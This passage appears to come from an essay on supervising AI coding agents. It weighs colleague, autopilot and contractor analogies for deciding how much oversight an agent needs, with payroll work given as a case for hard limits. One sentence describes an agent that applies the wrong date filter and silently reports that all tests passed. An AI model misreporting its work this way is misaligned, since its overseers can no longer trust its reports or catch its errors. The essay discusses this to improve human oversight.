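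A human colleague would know the firm after six months, but an agent might not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. A supervisor who thinks of the agent as a colleague may expect it to remember last month's conversation and to have a colleague's sense of what is off limits.

The autopilot is the least flattering comparison, and the best guide to the supervisor's weaknesses. It explains why she stops paying attention to a system that nearly always works, and why she may be out of practice when she has to take over. It also gives her a reason to set limits that don't depend on the machine's understanding. But a pilot gives an autopilot an exact heading and altitude, whereas an agent has to interpret an instruction like "add a date filter". An autopilot also sounds an alarm when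 it disconnects, while an agent that filters on the wrong date gives no warning and reports that all the tests have passed.

She can use different analogies for different parts of the same program. She can treat the agent like a contractor when it changes the colours on a page, since she can see at a glance whether she likes the result. For the monthly totals, the agent needs the background that a new colleague would get. For the payroll function, it needs hard limits like an autopilot's, however skilled it becomes.
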